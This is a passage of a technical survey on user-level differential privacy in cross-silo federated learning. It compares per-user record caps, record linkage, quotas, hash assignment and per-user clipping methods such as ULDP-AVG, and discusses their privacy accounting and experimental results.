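A greedy rule goes through the payments in order and keeps each one unless a customer in it has already reached the cap. Suppose the cap is one and the payments are A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E. The rule keeps A–B, skips B–C because B has reached the cap, keeps C–D and skips D–E. Without customer A, it keeps B–C and D–E instead. Removing one customer changes the whole selection, and the number of changes grows with the length of the chain.

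Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's My Data Too* that capping is trivial when each record has one owner. For shared records, even finding the largest selection that respects the cap is NP-hard, meaning no fast exact method is known. Ganesh and colleagues select records greedily. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) makes the joint selection in a distributed way, aiming to keep as much data as possible.

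Ganesh and colleagues deal with the instability by weakening the guarantee. Their fixed-graph privacy protects the contents of all of a user's records but treats the links between users and records as fixed. The selection then adds no privacy loss, provided it does not depend on the records' contents. They consider realistic attacks through the selection quite unlikely and call the counterexamples they know of "extremely brittle".

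*Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (Bobocea and Smith, 2026) gives a plausible case where the weaker guarantee is inadequate. If a messaging service trains a model to predict which users are in contact, the model may reveal a person's contacts even if every message were public. Fixed-graph privacy does not rule this out because it does not protect contacts.

Bobocea and Smith enforce the cap inside the training step instead. When no one has more than k records, their procedure computes the ordinary sum of the clipped gradients in each coordinate. Removing one person changes the sum it computes by at most k times the clipping bound, even if some people have more than k records. It may select different records at each step, which is safe because the bound holds at every step.

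In tests on two text-classification tasks, models trained with this full guarantee were almost as accurate as those trained with the fixed-graph method at the same μ. But training a model with about 27,000 parameters on 50,000 Reddit records took about five hours instead of nine minutes. The procedure also runs on the complete network of people and records, which no single silo has.

### Flags "given privately"

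Kato and colleagues prove their theorem on the condition that the flags are "given privately". They set aside the question of how to generate such flags because ULDP-GROUP-k is only a baseline for their own method.

The condition is vague. The proof requires that each user's flags depend only on that user's records, which is easier to check. Such flags need no noise, because outsiders see only the final model and the guarantee for k records already covers the flags' effect on it. The condition can hardly mean that the federation publishes the flags, since they have a row for every user and would show who is in the data.

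For their experiments, Kato and colleagues chose the flags to waste few records, "despite the potential privacy concerns". Fixed quotas for each hospital waste records. With quotas of 2, 1 and 1, a patient whose four admissions are all at the first hospital contributes only two of them. If the federation knows where her records are, it can assign all four flags to records she has. The model's guarantee still holds as long as the federation assigns flags for each patient separately. Passing her unused flags to another patient would break it, as the alphabetical quota does.

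The silos can still learn something from the flags. Suppose the cap is four, the federation truncates, and hospital C receives a 0 for one of a patient's two records. The hospital can infer that she has at least three records at other hospitals.

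## How can silos agree on a cap without revealing who their users are?

A cap of four records per patient is easy for one hospital to enforce but hard for several hospitals to enforce together. If a patient has three admissions at hospital A and three at hospital B, she is below the cap at each, but the federation trains on six of her records. Somebody has to know her total to enforce the cap, and finding it means comparing patient lists that the hospitals may not be allowed to share. Kato and colleagues, who assume that records are already matched, concede that choosing the cap k takes detailed knowledge of how the data are spread and "might breach the trust model".

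The hospitals could match their patients, give each hospital a fixed quota, or use a hash function to assign each patient to a single hospital.

### Matching patients

Privacy-preserving record linkage finds the same person in several databases without exchanging names. In a common version, the hospitals share a secret key. Each hospital writes a patient's name, date of birth and sex in a standard format, then feeds them and the key into a hash function, which turns any text into a code of fixed length. With the same key, the same details always give the same code. A coordinator without the key compares the codes and issues a common identifier for each match.

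The key is essential because 100,000 surnames, 36,500 birth dates and two sexes give only about seven billion combinations. Without a key, a coordinator could hash them all within minutes and look up every patient.

A single typing error changes the whole code, so the codes for Meyer and Meier don't match. Some systems therefore compute several codes from different combinations of a person's details. Others split each name into pairs of letters and hash each pair to a few positions in a string of bits, so that similar names give similar strings. This tolerates errors but leaks more, because common names produce common patterns that an attacker may recognise.

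Linkage discards the least data, since a patient loses records only if she has more than k in the whole federation. It also reveals the most, because the coordinator learns which hospitals share a patient and can identify the patient if one hospital gives it the key.

Kato and colleagues designed a protocol that hides even the totals. For each patient, the hospitals share a random number that the server doesn't know. Each hospital multiplies its count of the patient's records by this number, and secure aggregation shows the server only the sum, which is the patient's total multiplied by an unknown factor. The server inverts this sum and sends back the result in encrypted form. The hospitals use it to weight the patient's updates but cannot read it. The protocol was built for a method that limits each user's influence instead of dropping records. It cannot enforce a cap, because a hospital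 would have to know which records to leave out. It also requires common patient identifiers, so the hospitals still need to link their records.

Enforcing a cap requires some record of which users have reached it. *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory* (2026) connects this requirement to the memory that private algorithms need to process streaming data. In its proof, several players process parts of the data in turn, and each tells the next which users have exceeded their limits. Hospitals could do the same, but each would then receive a list of the previous hospitals' most frequent patients.

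### When matching fails

A missed match gives one patient two identifiers and therefore two caps, so she can contribute 2k records. In the worst case, all her records are at the smallest of the three example hospitals. With k = 4, the federation would then report ε ≈ 14, the value for four records, although her eight records give ε ≈ 34. A patient with m identifiers can contribute mk records.

The opposite error merges two patients into one. They then share a cap, so less of their data is used, and the privacy guarantee also weakens. If one of them leaves, the filter may replace her records with the other's, removing up to k records and adding up to k others. This makes at most 2k changes however many people share the identifier, provided that no one's presence affects how the federation matches the others. When it is unclear whether several entries belong to one patient, merging them is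 therefore at least as safe for privacy as keeping them separate.

Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, point out that the people who split their activity across the most identifiers are often those who care most about privacy. Their example is someone who opens a new private browser session for each visit to an embarrassing website. A patient who gives a different name at a sexual-health clinic would likewise get the weakest protection. They also note that enforcing a cap conflicts with data minimisation, because an organisation must keep stable identifiers that it could otherwise delete.

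### Quotas and assignment by hash

With fixed quotas, silos don't need to link patient records. If the quotas add up to k, no patient can contribute more than k records in total, and the privacy loss is usually lower than if all k could come from the weakest silo. The cap holds even if hospitals A and B spell a patient's name differently. It can fail only if one hospital registers the same patient twice, because that patient can then use the hospital's quota twice.

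Quotas waste data when all of a patient's records are in one silo, which is usual. In the English hospital data, 81.5% of patients attended only one trust during the year. Quotas also work poorly in large federations. With 50 hospitals and a cap of four, 46 hospitals would have a quota of zero.

Hospitals can use a hash to assign each patient to a single hospital. Every hospital applies the same keyed hash to a shared identifier, such as a national health number, and the result determines which hospital may use the patient's records. That hospital may use at most k of them, and the others may use none. The hospitals exchange only the key.

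However, the result doesn't depend on which hospitals she has visited, so her home may be one she has never been to. If S hospitals are assigned equal shares of patients, each record has a one in S chance of being at its patient's home, and the federation trains on about 1/S of its data. Unequal shares help only a little. Hospitals with 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 admissions keep about 23,000 of the 70,000 with equal shares, and 30,000 with shares in proportion to size. The most they can keep is 40,000, by assigning every patient to the largest hospital, but then only that hospital contributes data.

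Equal quotas of k/S keep at least as many records on average as the hash does. If a patient has n records at a hospital, the quota keeps the smaller of n and k/S. The hash keeps the smaller of n and k, but only with probability 1/S, so its average is the smaller of n/S and k/S. The hash is therefore useful only where quotas would fall below one record. With fifty hospitals, it keeps at most 2% of the data on average.

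The hospitals could instead use the hash to choose only among those that hold a patient's records. This would lose far less data, but they would first have to find out which hospitals those are.

| | Linkage | Quotas | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals exchange | codes and counts | the quotas | a secret key |
| What leaks about patients | which hospitals share them | nothing | nothing |
| Records lost | those above k in total | those above each hospital's quota | all those outside the home hospital, and any above k |
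| Effect of two identities | up to 2k records | none, unless both are at one hospital | up to 2k records |

For a handful of hospitals, quotas are the best choice unless linkage already exists. A large federation with a small cap needs linkage.

### How large should the cap be?

A small cap discards data and biases what remains towards people with few records, while a large cap requires more noise. Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, analyse this trade-off first for a simple sum. User i contributes a number xᵢ, the curator cuts every contribution down to at most T, and Laplace noise of scale T/ε protects the total. The expected error is at most

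T/ε + Σᵢ max(0, xᵢ − T).

Raising the cap T by one adds 1/ε to the first term and subtracts one from the second for each user still above the cap. The two effects balance when about 1/ε users are above the cap, so the best cap is the (1/ε)-th largest contribution. With ε = 0.1, this is the tenth largest, regardless of the number of users. The true error is at least half the bound, so the rule is nearly optimal. Amin and colleagues tested it by counting the 20 million film ratings of 138,000 MovieLens users. Capping at the median or the 95th percentile was about right for one value of ε and much worse for others.

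Amin and colleagues prove a bound for model training in which the noise depends on k/n_k, where n_k is the number of records that remain under the cap. The bias depends on the share of records that remain and on how much users' data differ. If everyone's data were alike, a cap would cause no bias. The bound on the bias is crude, since it allows the loss to rise by 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1 when a tenth of the records are removed. Amin and colleagues also argue that the combined error from bias and noise doesn't vanish as the data grow, but this follows from their assumption that the users with the most records supply a constant share of all data, which hardly fits hospital patients.

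The ratio k/n_k also matters for DP-SGD. With batches of B records on average, the sampling rate is B/n_k, so a patient with k records has

μ ≈ k · (B/n_k) · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

where T is now the number of steps. Take a hospital with 5,000 patients and 10,000 admissions, where half the patients have one admission and a few have more than sixteen. It trains as in the earlier examples, with B = 100, σ = 5, 100,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵.

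| Cap | Admissions kept | Noise for the same guarantee, relative to a cap of one | ε for a patient if σ stays at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 7,500 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 9,000 | 2.2 | 16 |
| 8 | 9,700 | 4.1 | 36 |
| 16 | 9,950 | 8.0 | 96 |

Raising the cap from one to two adds 2,500 admissions and increases the noise by a third, while raising it from eight to sixteen adds 250 and nearly doubles the noise.

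A larger cap needs more noise because patients have unequal numbers of admissions. If every patient had at least k admissions, n_k would grow in step with k, and a larger cap would need no extra noise. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) calculated that the cap had almost no effect on the noise for 1,024 users with 32 examples each.

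In practice, users have different numbers of records. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Ganesh and Charles (2025) tested a language model of 350 million parameters on two datasets, StackOverflow and CC-News. For DP-SGD that samples single examples, the median number of examples per user worked well as the cap. This may be because the median keeps the noise low. At least half of the N users have at least the median number of records, m, so the number of records kept, n_m, is at least mN/2. The noise scales with m/n_m, so it is at most twice that for a cap of one. The median was a poor choice for the MovieLens sum, which is a single number. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter at every step, so giving up more data for less noise is probably worthwhile.

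The median is not always the best cap, though. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on Enron emails. The median sender had 2 emails in the training data and the most prolific had 5,049. The table gives the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| ε per sender | Cap 2 | Cap 5 | Cap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.67 | 34.26 | 35.23 |
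| 3 | 32.01 | 30.92 | 31.45 |
| 8 | 30.13 | 28.74 | 28.51 |
| No privacy | 23.00 | 19.88 | 19.53 |

A cap of five beat the median at every ε, and a cap of ten was best only when the guarantee was weak. Chua and colleagues repeated emails from senders who had fewer than the cap, k, which may have worsened the results for larger caps. Keeping each sender's longest emails instead of random ones lowered perplexity by up to 0.3. On a second dataset, of book summaries, neither the size of the cap nor the way records were selected usually made much difference.

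### What it costs to choose k from the data

If a hospital computes the exact median number of admissions per patient and uses it as the cap, it releases information about its patients without privacy protection. Amin and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that this negates the formal guarantee of everything that follows, even if the leak seems harmless. The same applies when an analyst chooses the cap after looking through the data.

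National statistics or another public source can supply k without any privacy loss. Otherwise, the hospital can estimate a quantile privately. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), on measuring online advertising, does this with the exponential mechanism, which chooses at random among candidate caps and favours those near the target quantile. The choice adds at most αε²/8 to the Rényi privacy loss. With ε = 0.5 this is 0.03α, about 2% of the loss from the run with a cap of two in the example above. If five hospitals each chose a quota this way, the added loss for a patient of all five would be five times as large, which is still modest.

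*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) also sets missing bounds with a private quantile, the 83rd percentile. For histograms, *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) gives a method whose choice is within a factor of two of the best when the domain is bounded. Estimating a quantile uses little of the privacy budget, but no single quantile suits every task. Training several models to find the best cap would use much more of the budget, because every run uses the patients' data.

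A federation that selects k privately should fix its target ε first and set the noise once it knows k. If it fixes the noise first, the final ε depends on the data. Computing the median of patients' totals also requires linking their records across hospitals, whereas a hospital can choose a quota from its own records.

### Who loses records?

The cap removes records from the patients who have the most records. In the example hospital, suppose 900 of the 5,000 patients have three or more admissions each and together account for 4,300 of the 10,000 admissions. With a cap of two, they account for 1,800 of the remaining 7,500, so their share of the training data falls from 43% to 24%. Many of these patients will have chronic illnesses, and exclusion would remove them from the data altogether.

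Under quotas, a chronically ill patient who stays with one hospital loses most of her records, while an equally ill patient who moves between hospitals may keep all of hers.

Amin and colleagues observe in the 2019 paper that very active users often behave differently from occasional ones, so a model trained on less of their data may serve them worse. There is little direct evidence of this. Kato and colleagues warn of bias from removed records, but both they and Chua and colleagues report accuracy only for the whole test set, not separately for the people whose records the filter removed. A hospital could easily measure the effect by comparing models trained with and without the cap on frequently admitted patients.

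Whether the shift is a bias depends on the model's purpose. If the model should work equally well for every patient, a training set in which some patients appear forty times is already unbalanced, and a cap partly corrects this. If it should predict the outcome of the next admission, frequent patients should count for more because they will account for more admissions.

### Individual budgets instead of a low cap

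In *User-Level Differential Privacy in Medical Machine Learning*, Kaiser, Eigenmann and colleagues (2025) keep the records and reduce what each may reveal. Their method gives every patient the same total privacy budget and divides it among that patient's records. If a patient has ten X-rays, each gets about a tenth of the budget.

They do this in two ways. The first samples records at a lower rate if they belong to patients with many records, so that all patients enter batches about equally often. The second samples all records at the same rate but clips each gradient to a length inversely proportional to the patient's number of records. Under the estimate for μ, the first method would let the example hospital use all 10,000 admissions while adding only as much noise as a cap of one requires.

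Kaiser and colleagues tested both on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, who have between 1 and 92 images each. They trained an image classifier to detect five conditions, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for each patient, and averaged the results of five runs. With an ordinary cap, which gives every record the same small share of the budget, the classifier got worse as they raised the cap from 1 to 64. With individual budgets, the cap hardly affected performance, and the classifier did about as well as one trained with record-level privacy. The two ways of dividing the budget did about equally well, and training without privacy did best.

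The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage, because Kaiser and colleagues calculate group privacy with the loose (ε, δ) rule. That rule overstates the privacy loss most for an ordinary cap, where it applies a large group size to every patient. A tighter calculation would narrow the gap but not close it, because k/n_k is still up to about 19 times as large at a cap of 64 as at a cap of one.

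Individual budgets also don't restore frequent patients' former influence. The model learns from a greater variety of images from a patient with ten X-rays, but she has about as much influence as a patient with one.

The method treats the number of records per patient as public, which Kaiser and colleagues consider an acceptable risk in most cases. This is debatable for chest X-rays, since 92 images of one patient suggest a serious illness. Kaiser and colleagues also describe a version that keeps the counts private by dropping a patient from training once she has used up her privacy budget. They didn't pursue it because the model tends to lose what it learned from dropped patients.

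They have not yet tested the method in federated learning, but plan to. To divide one privacy budget across a patient's records at several hospitals, the federation would need to know how many records she has in total, which would require linking her records across hospitals. Each hospital could instead divide a local budget among the records it holds for her, and the federation would add up the privacy losses across hospitals.

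### What would real federations accept?

In *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on cross-silo federated learning projects, mostly in healthcare and finance. The study does not cover caps or record linkage, but its findings suggest which arrangements are realistic.

Every deployment had one trusted coordinator, and legal contracts governed the projects. This arrangement suits linkage through a coordinator, which could compare codes under a contract that forbids it from seeking the key. Passing lists from one silo to the next looks much less realistic. One interviewee from finance said that outside partners wanted to talk only to the coordinator, not to each other.

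Linkage is also harder to set up than quotas, which require only a few numbers in the contract. Organisations name and store the same information differently, and some still keep their data in spreadsheets, which makes missed matches more likely. Privacy law can vary between states or provinces, and every organisation's legal team has to agree. Some projects use no privacy-enhancing technology because the participants see no need for it, and they are unlikely to set up linkage just to enforce a cap. PCORnet shows that linkage is possible on a large scale, but it is an established research network.

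For some federations the choice may hardly matter. One researcher described datasets of dozens to perhaps low hundreds of records per institution. A hospital with 200 records and batches of 100 uses each record in half of its training steps. With σ = 5, 1,000 steps already give ε ≈ 18, even if each patient has only one record.

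## Is it better to limit each user's influence directly?

A cap limits how many of a patient's records a federation uses, and the noise must then hide that many records even for patients who have only one. The alternative is to use all of a patient's records and limit their combined effect on the model. Kato and colleagues' ULDP-AVG does this without a cap, filter or group conversion. For the same guarantee, it usually has less noise relative to what it learns from the patients. But this advantage depends on how the federation weights the silos, and it can disappear when every patient has only one or two records.

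### Clipping a whole silo's update

The simplest direct method is ULDP-NAIVE, which Kato and colleagues use as a baseline. Each silo trains for several passes and clips its whole update to length C. As described earlier, they take the sensitivity of the summed update to one user to be |S|·C for |S| silos. Each silo adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²C²|S|, so the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ|S|C. The Rényi differential privacy bound at order α is then α/(2σ²) per round and Tα/(2σ²) for T rounds.

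This sensitivity is too small by a factor of two. Clipping keeps a silo's update within C of zero, with or without the patient's records, but two such updates can be 2C apart. Suppose a model has one parameter, and a patient's fifty admissions push it up strongly while everyone else's push it down. The clipped update is +C with her records and −C without them. Across all silos, she can move the sum by 2|S|C, so the correct privacy loss is four times as large, 2Tα/σ². With σ = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, 25 rounds give an ε of 10.7 instead of 4.73.

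The model also learns very little per round. The summed update has length at most |S|C, while the noise in its direction has a standard deviation of σ|S|C. With σ = 5, this standard deviation is at least five times the length of the update, however many patients the hospitals have.

### Clipping each user's update

ULDP-AVG clips the update from each patient instead. One round runs as follows:

1. A silo starts from the shared model and trains for Q passes on one patient's records alone.
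2. It clips the resulting change in the parameters to length C.
3. It multiplies the clipped change by a weight, w(s,u), for user u in silo s.
4. It repeats this for all its patients, adds up the results and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC/√|S| to every coordinate.
5. The server receives the sum over all silos through secure aggregation, divides it by the number of users times the number of silos, and updates the model.

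Each user's weights add up to 1 over all silos. Consider again the patient with one record at hospital A, four at B and two at C. With equal weights, she can move each hospital's total by at most C/3, so she can move the sum by at most C. In general, her influence is at most

Σ_s w(s,u)·C = C.

There is no factor of two here because the silo trains on each patient separately, so removing one patient removes her terms from the sum without changing anyone else's. If neighbouring databases may instead contain the same patient with different records, she can change the sum by up to 2C.

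The variances of the silos' noise add up to |S| · σ²C²/|S| = σ²C². The sum is therefore a Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier σ, whose Rényi differential privacy parameter at order α is α/(2σ²) per round and Tα/(2σ²) over T rounds. With σ = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is 4.73 after 25 rounds and 10.7 after 100. This ε does not depend on how many records a patient has or how many silos hold them. It does not depend on Q either, because each silo adds noise only after local training, whereas DP-SGD adds noise at every step and its ε must account for each one.

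ULDP-SGD is the same method with a single gradient instead of the Q passes. It has the same guarantee per round but needs more rounds, so Kato and colleagues recommend it only for federations with fast networks.

Per-user training takes more computation than ordinary training, though the silos send no more data. It can also produce poor updates, because each is computed from a few records of one person. Under standard smoothness assumptions, Kato and colleagues prove that ULDP-AVG converges like ordinary federated averaging with each user-silo pair as a participant, apart from two extra error terms. One comes from noise and shrinks as the number of users grows. The other comes from clipping and weighting, and more rounds do not remove it.

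Some models can't be trained this way. The loss function for survival times in one of the paper's datasets compares records with each other, so Kato and colleagues gave every user several records in each silo. A real patient usually has only one survival time, so there would be no second record from the same patient to compare it with.

### Sampling users

The server can also sample users, including each one in a round with probability q and setting the weights of the rest to zero. Every silo has to use the same sample. With σ = 5, 100 rounds and q = 0.1, sampling lowers μ from 2 to about 0.2 and the estimated ε from 10 to about 0.7.

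Much of this gain comes from a higher ratio of noise to patients. The sum now contains a tenth as many patients but the same amount of noise, so the ratio is ten times as high. Including everyone and raising σ to 50 would give the same ratio and almost the same μ. At this noise level, the main benefit of sampling is that the silos train on only a tenth of their patients per round.

Kato and colleagues kept σ at 5 when they tested sampling. On MNIST with 10,000 users, lower sampling rates greatly improved the privacy guarantee and reduced accuracy only slightly. On credit-card data with 1,000 users, they judged the loss of accuracy acceptable at moderate rates, such as q = 0.7. Larger federations can tolerate more noise with or without sampling.

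The server can identify the sampled users, so the smaller ε holds only against people who see the final model but not the sample. Kato and colleagues outline a cryptographic way to hide the sample from the server, but it adds work for every user and allows only certain sampling rates.

### How much weight should each silo get?

Equal weights of 1/|S| are the easiest choice. They keep each patient's total influence within C, whichever hospitals she has visited, so the hospitals do not need to link their patients' records. Each hospital only has to know which of its own records belong to the same patient. The hospitals do need to link records if the server samples users or if the weights depend on where a patient's records are.

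But with equal weights, patients who use only one hospital have much less influence than the limit allows, and most patients in the English hospital data attended only one trust. In a federation of five hospitals, such a patient can move the sum by at most C/5, while the noise must still be scaled to a movement of C. For a model trained mostly on such patients, this is as bad as multiplying the noise by five, or by fifty in a federation of fifty hospitals.

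Kato and colleagues therefore propose weights in proportion to a patient's records. The patient with one, four and two records gets weights of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and a patient with records at only one hospital gets a weight of 1 there. They reason that an update based on more records is usually a better estimate. These weights depend only on the patient's own records, so removing another patient does not change them.

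In a test on credit-card data with 5, 20 and 50 silos, record-based weights had the largest advantage when each user's records were concentrated in a few silos. The advantage grew with the number of silos.

However, a hospital that knows a patient's weight can work out how many records she has elsewhere. The encrypted protocol of Kato and colleagues prevents this. The server receives each patient's total multiplied by a random number hidden from the server, inverts the product, and encrypts the inverse with the Paillier system. This system lets a hospital add encrypted numbers, and multiply them by known ones, without decrypting them.

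In each round, a hospital multiplies the encrypted inverse by the random number to cancel the blinding, and then by its own count of the patient's records. This gives her encrypted weight. The hospital multiplies each coordinate of her clipped update by this weight, sums the results over all its patients and adds its noise. Secure aggregation then combines the hospitals' results, and the server decrypts only the total.

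Paillier encryption works with whole numbers, so the protocol has to avoid fractions such as 4/7. It multiplies everything by a number divisible by every possible record total. If a patient can have up to 2,000 records, that number has about 867 digits, and the 3,072-bit key used in the paper has room for about 924. Much larger totals would require a longer key or an agreement to allow only a few totals, such as 10, 100 and 1,000.

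Speed is a more serious limit. A hospital with 5,000 patients and a model of 20,000 parameters would need 100 million encrypted multiplications per round. Kato and colleagues found that running time grew in proportion to the number of parameters and users. The method was practical on two medical benchmarks, using models with fewer than 100 parameters. They leave models with millions of parameters to future work and suggest that trusted hardware could replace the encryption.

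A simpler compromise would be to give each hospital one public weight that applies to all its patients. If the weights add up to 1, the guarantee holds without linkage or encryption. When most patients are at large hospitals, giving those hospitals larger weights would waste less of the allowed influence than equal weights would.

### Comparing the methods for one gradient step

Suppose the 5,000 patients and 10,000 admissions from the example in the discussion of caps are spread over five hospitals instead of one. Each patient visits only one hospital, but the guarantee must still allow for patients who visit several. The hospitals take one gradient step on all their data, and secure aggregation reveals only the sum.

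To reach a given μ, every method needs noise equal to its sensitivity divided by μ. The table shows the ratio of the longest possible sum to this sensitivity. The sum is longest when all clipped gradients have full length and point the same way. A higher ratio means less noise relative to the signal.

| Method | Longest possible sum | Sensitivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULDP-NAIVE | 5C | 10C | 0.5 |
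| Group route, cap of 1 | 5,000R | R | 5,000 |
| Group route, cap of 2 | 7,500R | 2R | 3,750 |
| Group route, cap of 4 | 9,000R | 4R | 2,250 |
| Group route, cap of 8 | 9,700R | 8R | 1,210 |
| Per-user clipping, equal weights | 1,000C | C | 1,000 |
| Per-user clipping, weights by records | 5,000C | C | 5,000 |

With record-based weights, the ratio for per-user clipping is always the number of users. The group route can reach this ratio only if every user has at least as many records as the cap allows. A cap of one reaches it but discards half the admissions, while per-user clipping uses all of them. But with equal weights, per-user clipping does worse here than a cap of eight.

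The ratios for the group route assume that the accounting includes the noise from all five hospitals. If each hospital adds noise with standard deviation σR, the noise in the sum has standard deviation √5·σR, and a patient with four records can move the sum by at most 4R. This gives μ = 4/(√5·σ), or 0.36 with σ = 5. The theorem on ULDP-GROUP-k includes only one hospital's noise and would give 0.8. To guarantee μ = 0.36 under that theorem, every hospital would have to add √5 times as much noise, and the ratio for a cap of four would fall from 2,250 to about 1,000. Part of the advantage that Kato and colleagues report for ULDP-AVG therefore arises because they count the summed noise for ULDP-AVG but only one hospital's noise for ULDP-GROUP-k.

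### Why several local steps spoil the argument

The group-privacy approach can safely count the total noise from all silos when they combine their updates after every step. But silos usually take many steps between rounds, and later steps can reveal how little noise earlier steps added.

Suppose 25 hospitals each add noise with standard deviation R at every step, so their summed noise has standard deviation 5R per step. In the first step, one record at hospital A pushes the model's only parameter up by R. If the parameter is then above a certain threshold, the 100 other records in the hospital's next batch all push it up. Otherwise, they all push it down.

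The second step thus moves the total by +100R or −100R, which is far too much for the summed noise to hide. Anyone who sees the total learns whether hospital A's parameter was above the threshold after the first step, and only hospital A's own noise obscured the record's effect on that result. With the threshold halfway between the two expected values, an attacker who starts from even odds can guess correctly 69% of the time whether the record was there. With two separate releases that had the full summed noise, the attacker would be right at most 56% of the time.

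*On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) proposes a way to count the summed noise over several local steps. Each of N parties adds noise of σ/√N, and the accounting treats every local step as if the parties had released its sum. The paper describes the result as an upper bound, because the parties release only the total over all steps. But in the example this accounting would give 56%, which is too low. A federation should therefore use this accounting only if it can rule out that a silo's later steps reveal its own earlier noise. ULDP-AVG doesn't have this problem, because no noise enters its local training.

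### What if the server sees every update?

The group route doesn't need secure aggregation. Each hospital's own noise protects its records, so the user-level guarantee derived from this protection holds even if the server sees every update separately.

In ULDP-AVG, each silo adds only its share of the noise, so the guarantee may depend on secure aggregation. Whether it does depends on the weights. A patient can move one silo's update by w(s,u)·C, and the noise there has a standard deviation of σC/√|S|. If the server sees all the updates separately for T rounds, the combined loss is

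μ = √(|S| · Σ_s w(s,u)²) · √T/σ.

With equal weights the first square root is 1, so the guarantee against the server is as strong as the guarantee for the sum. If all of a patient's weight is at one silo, μ is √|S| times as large. With five hospitals, σ = 5 and 25 rounds, this raises her ε from 4.4 to 11.5. For the patient with one, four and two records at three hospitals, μ rises by only 13%.

The weights that waste the least influence rely the most on secure aggregation and are the most vulnerable if silos collude. If one silo secretly adds no noise, ULDP-AVG has less noise for everybody, whereas in the group approach only that silo's records lose their protection.

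Partial aggregation would weaken ULDP-AVG too. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) studies federations in which an observer sees a separate sum for each region. If a region has m of the |S| silos, its sum contains only m/|S| of the noise variance. With record-based weights, a patient whose hospitals are all in that region would have a μ √(|S|/m) times as large as intended. Such a federation would have to add enough noise for the region with the fewest silos.

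### The experiments of Kato and colleagues

Kato and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets. For credit-card fraud they used about 25,000 records and a network with about 4,000 parameters, and for MNIST 60,000 images and a network with about 20,000 parameters. They divided each of these two datasets among five silos. The other two, HeartDisease (four silos) and TcgaBrca (six silos), are small medical benchmarks, and their models had fewer than 100 parameters.

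None of the datasets identified users across silos, so the experimenters assigned the records to artificial users. They divided the credit-card data among either 100 users, with an average of about 250 records each, or 1,000 users, with about 25 each. They divided MNIST among either 100 users, with an average of about 600 images each, or 10,000 users, with about 6 each. Some tests spread the records evenly, while others gave some users many more records than the rest and concentrated each user's records in a few silos.

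All private methods used σ = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ and therefore ended with different values of ε, so each comparison involves both accuracy and privacy. For the group route, Kato and colleagues tried caps of 2, 8, the median and the maximum number of records per user.

| Method | Accuracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| ULDP-NAIVE | much lower than the others | low stated ε, but too low by the factor of two in sensitivity |
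| ULDP-GROUP-k | reasonably high, especially with few records per user | very large ε in most tests |
| ULDP-AVG | competitive, but below training without privacy | small ε |
| ULDP-AVG with record-based weights | competitive, with much faster convergence | same ε as with equal weights |
| ULDP-SGD | slower convergence than ULDP-AVG | same ε per round |

With 1,000 credit-card users, the group route with the median or maximum cap was more accurate than ULDP-AVG, but its ε was much larger. On MNIST with 10,000 users, a cap of two also gave a reasonably small ε, because the silos were large and DP-SGD could sample each image rarely. Kato and colleagues conclude that the group route may be the better choice if users have only one or two records each and the silos have many.

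The ratio in the table for a single gradient step helps explain this. If 10,000 users have an average of six images each, spread at random, nearly all have at least two. The cap keeps almost 20,000 images with a sensitivity of two, so the ratio is close to 10,000, the number of users. Almost none of the noise the group route adds is unnecessary, although it trains on only a third of the images.

ULDP-AVG did worst on MNIST with 100 users who each had at most two of the ten digits. A model trained on one user's images learns to recognise only those digits, and averaging 100 such models gives a poor model. The two-digit limit mattered less with 10,000 users. It also had less effect on ordinary training within each silo, which mixes the images of many users in every batch.

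This weakness may matter more in hospitals than the other results suggest. In most tests, Kato and colleagues assigned records to users at random, so each user's records were about as varied as the whole dataset. Real patients have particular illnesses, so their records are probably more like those in the test with two digits. A federation with few patients should therefore test ULDP-AVG on real patient histories before choosing it.

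The experiments also don't compare the methods at the same ε with the best available accounting for each. A group conversion tighter than Mironov's would narrow the gap, especially for small caps, but caps of dozens or hundreds of records would still give a very large ε.

### Protecting people within each batch

In their 2022 preprint, Marathe and colleagues tried both approaches inside the silos. They assume that the silos trust neither each other nor the server, so each silo adds all the noise needed to protect its own users.

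LocalGroupDP uses group privacy. In every batch, the silo counts the records of the person who has the most, calls this number Z, and adds enough noise to protect groups of Z records. HiGradAvgDP limits each person's influence instead. The silo clips each record's gradient to length C, averages each person's clipped gradients in the batch, and adds up these averages. A person can then move the sum by at most C, however many records they have in the batch.

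The 16-silo tests described earlier had a target of ε = 4. The FEMNIST dataset had 3,500 people with an average of 145 handwritten characters each, and the Shakespeare dataset had 660 roles from the plays with an average of 4,484 text samples each. The table shows how much worse the models in these tests were than models trained with record-level privacy.

| Method | FEMNIST | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
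| LocalGroupDP | 15% | 18% |
| HiGradAvgDP | 22% | worse than all other methods |

Record-level privacy alone made the models 8% and 22% worse than models trained without privacy. UserLDP, a third method that hides a silo's whole batch, did far worse than LocalGroupDP on both datasets.

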